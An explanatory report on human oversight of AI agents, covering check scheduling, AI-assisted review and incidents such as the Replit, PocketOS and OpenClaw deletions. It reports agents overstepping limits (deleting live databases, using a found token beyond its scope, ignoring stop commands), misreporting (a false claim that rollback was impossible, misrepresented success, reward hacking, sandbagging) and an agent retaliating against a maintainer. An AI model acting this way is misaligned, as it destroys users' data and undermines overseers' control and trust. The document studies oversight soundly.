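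The experiment would have to be fairly large. The reading times in Zhou and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. If stopping times varied as much and each person were timed once, the experiment would need roughly 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-second reduction. Having each person watch several runs would reduce that number.

The average time to stop could mislead even in a large experiment, because it leaves out everyone who never stops the agent. Suppose that without a statement, 20 of 100 people stop the agent, after 10 seconds on average. With a statement, the same 20 stop it after 8 seconds, and another 40 stop it after 25. The average rises from 10 seconds to about 19, although the statement helped everyone who reacted. The share of people who had stopped the agent by each moment would show the improvement, and the most important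 moment is just before the files are gone.

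## When users step in during a live web task

On live websites, agents make their own mistakes at unplanned moments. Researchers can record when users step in, but establishing when they should have is much harder. The recordings still help designers decide when an agent should stop and ask its user to check.

### Four hundred recorded tasks

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* describes CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web tasks with more than 4,200 actions by people and an agent. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, such as looking up information or shopping. They used a browser extension in which the agent highlights its next action on the page before taking it. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Users could let the action go ahead, pause the agent or take over, as often as they liked.

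The paper distinguishes four styles of supervision: hands-off, hands-on, collaborative task-solving and full takeover. Hands-off users never intervened, while the others did so at roughly one step in eight. The paper gives figures for two of the groups, with hands-on users intervening at 37 of 296 steps and takeover users at 11 of 131. Someone who takes over for good may need to intervene only once, so a low count can mean that the agent did well or that the user gave up on it.

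On the standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the user for 24. On the tasks users chose themselves, the averages were 72 and 14 seconds. The users' times understate the effort of supervising, because users also had to watch while the agent worked. Users gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7, about neutral, when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone.

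The recordings can't show what share of errors people caught. A user who never stepped in may have had an agent that made no mistakes, missed every mistake, or noticed some and let them go. Some people stepped in for reasons unrelated to errors, like the toothpaste buyers who discovered a preference partway through. Participants could also try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the worst attempts may be missing.

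### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers used the recordings to train models to predict whether a user would intervene at a given step. They tested the models on 251 steps, none from hands-off users, and people had intervened at 37 of them. The counts in this table are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Predictor | Steps flagged | Interventions predicted (of 37) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
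| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B before training | about 220 | 34 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 | 85.3% |

The paper reports an improvement of 61.4–63.4% over the base models. These figures match the rise in accuracy in percentage points. Gemma went from 23.9% to 85.3%, and a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, from 18.3% to 81.7%. The gain is large mainly because the base models were so inaccurate. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten. After training, it was only as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention, although it did anticipate 8 of the 37 interventions.

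Even a model that perfectly predicted when users intervene would not catch every agent error, because it learns to predict what users do. If users miss 60% of an agent's errors, such as picking the wrong date, the correct prediction for those errors is that users won't intervene.

The researchers then built the predictions into a web agent, so it asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people, four of them from the original group, rated it on effort, control, speed and similar qualities. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported an increase of 26.5%. Neither figure measures errors, and an agent that interrupts less can feel more useful even if its user misses more of its mistakes. Also, 12 of the 16 people had never used the earlier agent, so their ratings are not a direct comparison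 of the two.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

A designer can calculate when a check would save the most time, instead of predicting when users will intervene. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including booking a hotel, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task. They checked the other four only at the end, and seven of the eight were unhappy with this. But one also said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

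Participants mostly followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final screen looked right, and if it didn't, they went back through the steps to find where the run had first gone wrong. Then they told the agent how to correct the mistake and waited while it redid everything from that point. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the list had the agent clicking on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

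In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake, for example when it picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but did not find the first mistake. The agent had continued after that mistake, and participants had expected it to correct itself.

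Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a scheduling model. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of activity takes the same time at every step, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose × (m − i) + correct + redo × (j − m + 1) + T*(m − 1)],

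where the sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j, and T*(k) is the shortest expected time from step k to the end. The first term is the time for the check itself. The second applies if the agent has made no mistake. The sum covers each place where the first mistake could be, with the time to find it, explain it, redo the work from there and finish the task. A program starts at the last step and works backwards to find the quickest schedule.

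Each step in the model can have its own error rate, so the model places more checks where the agent is less reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed checks at almost every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong and that users never miss an error at a check, but those assumptions failed in the hotel and Overcooked trials.

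### Testing the schedule

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent. Each did three kinds of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error at the same point. Each person also did one run without an error, so that they would not expect a mistake every time.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by the schedule |
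|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Mean completion time fell 13.5% overall, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, but the saving depended heavily on where the error was. The schedule cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Users have to redo almost the whole task if they discover an early mistake at the end, but very little if the mistake was in the last step.

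These savings are probably larger than users would get in practice, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only make those runs longer. Some of the saved time was also spent waiting for the agent, which took up 78% of the average run, while the schedule made people spend more time confirming results. A user who can do something else while the agent works might prefer one check at the end, even if the task takes slightly longer.

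Still, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the schedule, 7 preferred a check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Each check took 38% less time on average, because people had to consider only the latest steps. Most also thought the schedule reduced errors, but the results cover time and preferences, not the share of errors that people caught at a check.

### How often to check

A simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check costs c seconds, each step fails with probability p, and redoing a step costs r seconds. A check every n steps adds c/n seconds per step. When a step fails, the agent has to redo the work from that step to the next check, which is about half the block on average, or r × n/2 seconds. Together,

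cost per step ≈ c/n + p × r × n/2.

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

n = √(2c/(p × r)).

With c = 10, p = 0.05 and r = 20, this gives n = √20, or about 4.5, so the user should check every four or five steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Redoing, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
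| 2 | 5 s | 1 s | 6 s |
| 4 | 2.5 s | 2 s | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 2 s | 2.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 10 | 1 s | 5 s | 6 s |

Any interval from three to seven steps keeps the total effort within about 10% of the minimum, so a rough guess at the agent's error rate is good enough. The formula is an approximation that assumes errors are rare, so it becomes unreliable when a block is likely to contain more than one.

Computer engineers have long used the same calculation to decide how often a long-running program should save its work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) traces it to a formula by Young, which assumes that a fault wastes, on average, half the interval between saves. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) extends it to errors detected only some time after they occur.

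If the user can't tell which step went wrong, the agent has to redo the whole block. The factor of 2 then drops out of the formula, and the best interval in the example falls to about three steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a more exact version of this rule and tests it on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. The model got about 5% of steps wrong. When a check counted as one, four or sixteen calls to the model, the best interval tested was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as predicted. But a program did the checking and never missed an error, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic without testing human checkers.

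People also take longer to check a long block than a short one. If a user needs 4 seconds to get back into the task and 1.5 seconds to check each new step, checking four steps still takes 10 seconds. But the 1.5 seconds per step adds up to the same total however often the user checks, so only the 4 seconds belongs in the formula. The best interval is then about three steps.

If users have to reread everything at each check, later checks take more work than early ones. Luo and Ding (2026) prove in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that, under certain assumptions, the gaps between checks should then stay the same or grow as the work proceeds. They tested this on web pages built in ten stages. Feedback after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave slightly better pages than feedback after stages 2, 5 and 8, with a third less to review. However, the difference in quality (7.74 against 7.56 out of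 10) was small for a sample of ten pages, and a language model played the human reviewer.

Deployed agents seem to work in fairly short stretches. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If a check takes 10 seconds and a redo takes 20, the best interval between checks is ten steps for an agent that fails at 1% of steps.

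### When people miss errors at a check

The formula assumes that the user notices every error at the next check. Suppose instead that they have a 40% chance of noticing an error at each check, which is about the share of silent defects that participants repaired in the planted-defect experiment. An error then survives one and a half extra blocks on average, so the agent has to redo four times as much work. The best interval between checks falls from four or five steps to about two, and the time lost per step doubles to about 9 seconds.

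But someone who has approved a wrong result may never look at it again. In that case, the 60% of errors that get past the first check stay in the finished work, however often the user checks. The best interval under the formula is then seven steps, with less than 3 seconds spent per step. This is less time than perfect checking takes because nobody corrects the errors that remain. The calculation therefore needs a penalty for errors left in the result. That penalty doesn't depend on the interval, so only better checks can reduce it.

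A second check of the same work helps only modestly. Zhao and colleagues give a rule for combining imperfect checks, which can be applied to the assertion experiment. Programmers in that experiment accepted 51% of incorrect assertions and 73.9% of correct ones. If 10% of assertions start out wrong, about 7% of those that pass one check are wrong, and 5% of those that pass two. The two checks would also reject 45% of the correct assertions. These estimates assume that the two people's mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when an error is hard for everyone to see, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

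### When an action cannot be undone

For an action such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file, the formula may have no redo time to use. The loss from a wrong action matters instead, and the check has to come before the action. With a check every five steps, only one step in five has a check immediately before it.

A check before an irreversible action is worthwhile if

chance of error × catch rate × loss > cost of the check.

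If the agent has a 5% chance of error and a check catches 40% of errors, a 10-second check is worthwhile when an error would lose more than 500 seconds of work, or a little over eight minutes. If the chance of error is one in a thousand, the loss has to exceed about seven hours. Losing a database could easily mean losing more work than that, so a check can be worthwhile even when the agent is almost always right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

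The agent also has to wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a request is pending, the user may refuse only after later steps have taken effect. It recommends placing checks where there is evidence that a person can still change the outcome.

### When attention falls with each check

The formula assumes that a reviewer is as reliable on the fiftieth check as on the first. Checking every four or five steps in a 200-step run means about 45 checks. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the later checks may catch far fewer errors. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who gets tired, asking for approval of every action let more dangerous actions through than asking less often.

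Adjusting the formula for missed errors can make this worse. If an error missed at one check can still be caught at the next, a lower catch rate requires more frequent checks, which tire the user further. In the example, the testers' catch rate of 17% early in a session would require a check at almost every step, and their rate of 5% after 50 or more prompts would require more than one check per step.

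## Whether help from AI improves human checking

More frequent checks help little if people miss most of the errors at each one. An AI assistant might help them catch more. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but it decided without them. When a person makes the final decision, the result also depends on how they respond to the AI's advice, especially when the advice is wrong.

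### An AI critic for code reviewers

An early experiment was encouraging. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads code and comments on possible bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with paid contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The researchers had contractors hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, so that they knew where the bugs were. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

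In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, so it would also have opened files in `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT's critique described this flaw, and a reviewer who had missed it could quickly confirm it by trying such a path.

Some contractors started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. But they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, so they contributed mainly by deleting its comments about invented bugs.

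The test may have favoured CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on bugs hidden in the same way. McAleese and colleagues also note that some contractors didn't know the Python libraries involved, and they expect that some people could outperform the model.

### Sorting real warnings from false ones

Removing false alarms can be a lot of work. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Similarly, AI models that check agents' traces for misbehaviour raise more false alarms when they catch more of it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a set of agent runs that people had labelled for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested newer models on these runs. When the best AI auditors wrongly flagged 5% of good runs, they caught nearly all the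 reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability).

A 5% false alarm rate is a problem when most runs are fine. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Suppose an auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate reads 1,000 sessions with the same 2% rate. It flags 16 of the 20 bad sessions and 49 of the 980 others, so three-quarters of its 65 flags are false. A person spending 10 minutes on each flag would need almost 11 hours to review them.

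That is still much faster than reading all 1,000 sessions, which would take about 167 hours. But the person has to keep reading carefully after a series of false alarms. If they recognise only 40% of the real problems that the auditor flags, the two together catch about 6 of the 20. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where nearly every case has to be caught.

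Automated code reviewers can create even more work. The three strictest models in Cuadron and Gupta's tests rejected 41–58% of correct implementations. If 50 of 1,000 changes were wrong, reviewers like these would flag about 390 to 550 correct changes for a person to check, along with at most 50 wrong ones.

AI help with checking should improve as models do. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors mistake an agent's honest failure for cheating, and found that a more capable monitor was better at telling the two apart. A user would want to know about either, but a failure may only need another try, while cheating casts doubt on everything else the agent reported.

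### When the AI is wrong

An assistant can also make a wrong answer seem right, which, unlike a false alarm, gives people no reason to look. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and which statements about a culture were true.

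People answered alone or with one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person answered the rest and could change Gemini's answers. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three people.

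People were right on 62.5% of the questions when working alone, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the split questions, so help seems to have made little difference overall. The result is different when the questions are separated by whether the AI got them right by itself. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts per 1,000 questions.

| Questions, per 1,000 | People right alone | People right with help |
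|---|---|---|
| *Candidate answers* | | |
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 (76%) | 546 (84%) |
| *Split questions* | | |
| Gemini wrong (366) | 132 (36.2%) | 80 (21.8%) |
| Gemini right (634) | 493 (78%) | 565 (89%) |

With help, people did better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, but the losses matter more for oversight because a person checking an AI is there to catch its mistakes. Where the AI was wrong, people gave 44% fewer correct answers with the candidate answers and about 40% fewer with the split questions.

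The robot tasks show the same pattern. People working alone correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while those who saw candidate answers rejected 81.2% and those who had split questions rejected 84.9%. People with help also wrongly rejected a smaller share of the safe plans.

Seeing the right answer often didn't help people choose it. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found the reasons for that answer more convincing. When questions were split into parts, Gemini often left people little to work out. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the parts.

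Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the changes. They collected the three sets of answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were assigned at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so a few unusually careful people could explain some of that difference. Just 746 of the 3,957 questions concerned an agent's actions, and 640 of those were about household robots.

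The effect of help also varied greatly by topic. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, where Sonnet was far more accurate than people working alone. On a set of factual questions that called for a web search, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet could not search the web when it wrote those answers, but some of the people working alone may have.

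### One scientist and a team of agents

People do not have to find every error themselves if agents can catch one another's. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents at an X-ray facility. A lead agent assigned work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew plots. Afterwards, an AI audited the complete message logs to trace who had made each corrected error and who had caught it first. A human annotator checked 21 of these correction histories and confirmed 18.

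In the three experiments, the scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialists' errors, and 23%, 5% and 17% of the lead agent's. The table combines the two kinds of error.

| Who caught the agents' errors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 15 (19%) | 12 (9%) | 26 (21%) |
| The agent that made the error | 33 (43%) | 40 (29%) | 54 (45%) |
| Another agent | 29 (38%) | 85 (62%) | 41 (34%) |
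| All caught errors | 77 | 137 | 121 |

These percentages leave out errors that nobody caught, so they are not catch rates. A typo also counts the same as a fault that could spoil an experiment.

Agents caught the most errors for one another in the second experiment. The lead agent had a smaller working memory than in the other two experiments, and its software had to condense the conversation 21 times to make room. The specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their programs, which they could inspect directly.

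The scientist often caught problems by looking at the results. In the third experiment, the agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw in a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. The specialist agent responsible then found that its program was not applying the setting properly and fixed it. The plot revealed the error because it showed where the instrument had actually measured. Another agent could have checked the setting again and reached the same wrong conclusion as the lead agent.

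The study shows that people and agents can catch different errors. It covered one scientist at one facility and had no comparison group working without agents, so it doesn't show whether the agents made the scientist a better checker.

### Evidence or another answer

How much an AI reviewer adds depends on whether the person still checks independently. Suppose a person catches 40% of an agent's errors and an AI reviewer catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the errors, so together they catch 76%. If the person instead accepts everything the AI accepts, together they catch at most 60%.

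Help seems to have reduced this independence in Shi and colleagues' study. Someone who could always choose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the answer of people working alone would have been right 78.0% of the time. When people saw Sonnet's candidates before answering, that maximum was 72.4%. Even 78.0% isn't achievable for now, because nobody knows in advance which answer to choose. Shi and colleagues tried various rules for choosing in 260 combinations of datasets and settings. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two sources.

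A second AI is a less independent checker than a person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of people working alone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI outputs may be more alike than human ones because models share weights, data and training methods. An AI reviewer can also pick up the agent's point of view from its trace. METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from agents involved in a hack. Hall and Thompson quote its warning that one of the reviewing models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

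Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether people's judgement stays independent if they answer before they see the AI's answer. Answering first did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who changed correct answers to match wrong recommendations.

Another approach is to show people the AI's search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its work this way. CriticGPT's comment about `/safedir` stated a conclusion, but it also gave reviewers something they could test.

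By contrast, one deception question concerned a trading agent that bought shares after insider tips. The agent told its manager about the tips but said it had not acted directly on them. According to the dataset, the message was not deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's candidate answers added no new facts, but they included the argument that the agent was trying to hide the real basis for the trade. All three people who saw this argument called the message deceptive, though with less confidence on average than those who had worked alone.

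Evidence also helps less when it comes from the agent's own account, as the ticks in the redesigned Magentic-UI interface did. An AI reviewer that had read only Grigorev's conversation with his agent might have agreed that `terraform destroy` was a logical way to remove the duplicates. A list of the servers and databases the command would delete would have shown him that the live course platform was among them.

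## Incidents in which the stop came too late, or in time

The agent was waiting for Grigorev's answer, so a list of everything `terraform destroy` would delete could have helped him. In many other incidents the agent did not wait, or nobody was looking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, into 12 types of failure between AI systems and the people who use or encounter them.

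A person took part at every step in 453 of the incidents, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the system acted by itself between the steps where a person took part. Four of the 12 types concern noticing, stopping or undoing an error. An incident can belong to several types, so the rows of this table overlap.

| Type of failure | All incidents (695) | Person involved at each step (453) | System acting by itself (242) |
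|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The error is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it taking effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the system or hand over to a person, and fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo the damage or put it right | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The agent in the app-building tool Lovable wrote an access check with the logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. The error went unnoticed, and more than 170 apps went live with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. Anyone who had tried to open a protected page without permission would have found the flaw.

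People have no real chance to stop an error when the agent finishes faster than anyone can react, or when it has no checkpoint for approval. Wang and colleagues don't count these two situations separately. In one example without a checkpoint, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration. The log recorded the export only after the data had left. An approval prompt would have helped only if the employee reading it recognized the trick.

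Stop commands can fail even when people notice the problem early. At an Australian telecommunications firm, an incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot could not recover the money already spent on each trip.

### What incident reports leave out

Errors that users catch seldom become news, so even 695 incidents can't show how often people catch errors, any more than Grigorev's could. If an agent made 1,000 serious errors and users stopped 990 of them, the other ten might all reach the newspapers. The collection would then contain the same ten incidents as if the agent had made only ten errors and users had caught none.

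Successful catches tend to be recorded only when something worse follows. Grigorev's cancellation of the first Terraform plan is public only because he lost the database later that evening. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's pull request because AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. His refusal kept the code out of the project but did not limit what else the agent could do.

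The table also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. Somebody eventually detected all 152 of the errors it counts as undetected, whereas the deletion of a company's database is hard to overlook in the first place. Errors that happen too fast to stop may therefore not be more common than unnoticed ones, even though 54 of the incidents with self-directed systems left no chance to step in and only 38 involved an unnoticed error.

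The collection is also incomplete because the search missed relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

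Neither database records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result, so timelines have to come from news reports and accounts from the people involved. These sources leave gaps.

| Incident | Error first visible | Someone noticed | Someone acted | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | Not reported | Day 9 of the project | By 18 July | The deletion, with a rollback |
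| Amazon's Kiro reportedly deletes part of a live service (December 2025) | Not public | Not public | Not public | The outage, after about 13 hours |
| OpenClaw deletes emails in bulk (February 2026) | As emails began to disappear | During the deletions | Straight away, but the first stop commands failed | Probably not the 200 or more deleted emails |
| A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database (24 April 2026) | During the nine-second deletion, at the earliest | Within 10 minutes | Within 10 minutes | The deletion, two days later |
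| A Claude model sends police a false tip (18 July 2026) | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October | The tip, apparently before it used up police time |

### A stop command that did not work

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, noticed her agent's error as it happened. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer at home and that she could direct from her phone. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails in bulk.

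Krebs on Security (2026) describes Yue's screenshots, which show her sending the agent instant messages ordering it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says that it had deleted and archived hundreds, and archived emails are easy to get back. All of this rests on Yue's own account. The news site TechCrunch could not independently verify it, according to AIChief.

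Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when its software condenses a long conversation. She had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, but that inbox never triggered compaction, so it could not have revealed the problem. She called relying on that experience a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She was not certain of the cause, though, as she had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

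The stop commands probably failed for a simpler reason. A version of OpenClaw (2026) dated the day after Yue's post added many new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that". This suggests that the software had previously passed such messages to the model as ordinary conversation instead of halting the run. Even in the new version, a phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "please stop deleting my emails" would presumably not count. A looser rule would sometimes halt the run by mistake, for example if a user asked the agent to find the nearest bus stop.

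Yue saw the error, understood it and tried to stop it, but lost time because the control on her phone did not work, so closer attention would not have helped her much. A stop button that ended the process directly, without relying on the wording of a message, would have saved some of the emails. Read-only access to the inbox would have saved all of them, and it would have been enough for the agent to do its task, since she had asked only for suggestions.

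### A deletion that took nine seconds

At PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, nobody had time to try a stop command. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

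Crane alerted Railway's chief executive in a public post within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data, and had restored a three-month-old backup. Car rental customers arrived on Saturday morning to find that the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

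Crane had his data back by Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Wang and colleagues use the incident as an example of an agent destroying the means of recovery, because the backups were deleted along with the database. But Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's dashboard, so much of the disruption happened while a usable copy existed.

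Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed far more than that, including deleting databases. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and offered no way to limit the token. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

Railway also kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it on the dashboard, in case they changed their mind, but deleted it immediately if a program made the request. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

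The new delay would have given Crane more than enough time to stop the deletion, since he raised the alarm in ten minutes. Without it, he would have had to notice, understand and stop the deletion in nine seconds, less time than many people need to read a command. He could have prevented it by checking the token's permissions before he stored it, but he would have had to do that during setup, before the agent ran.

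### A rollback that was supposed to be impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the coding service Replit when its agent deleted a live database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He had explicitly told the agent not to change any code without permission. He discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware. The reports don't establish how long the database had been gone by then, so it is unclear whether he could have stopped the deletion by watching more closely.

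The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Vanlightly, a software engineer, recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the available options. A user who trusted the agent's claim might have started rebuilding the database by hand, and the earlier version might have become unavailable in the meantime.

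Lemkin's instruction was only text that the model was supposed to follow, so it could not enforce the freeze. Replit's chief executive announced safeguards that don't depend on the model following instructions. The company would automatically separate development databases from those used by customers, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With separate databases, the agent could still have ignored the freeze, but it would have deleted only a development copy.

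### The disputed Kiro outage

The facts are much less settled in the case of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer assigned Kiro to fix a bug in December 2025, and it inherited the engineer's elevated access to the company's systems, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live services. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The AI Incident Database traces the claim that Kiro was at fault to anonymous Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times.

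Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Wang and colleagues repeat a report of a second outage, which Amazon denies.

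In both accounts, someone or something had more access than it should have had. They differ over whether to blame the tool that used the access or the people who granted it. Amazon did not say in its statement what Kiro did. A person typing the same commands with the same role would also have taken the service down, so the permissions needed correcting whoever was at fault.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A colleague might well have questioned a plan to delete a working environment to fix a bug. But nobody has said publicly whether an engineer was watching Kiro, saw what it was about to do or approved it, so the incident is poor evidence about how closely users pay attention to agents.

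### A false tip that stood for 81 days

A mistake can also go unnoticed because nobody is supervising the individual actions. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the page's tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

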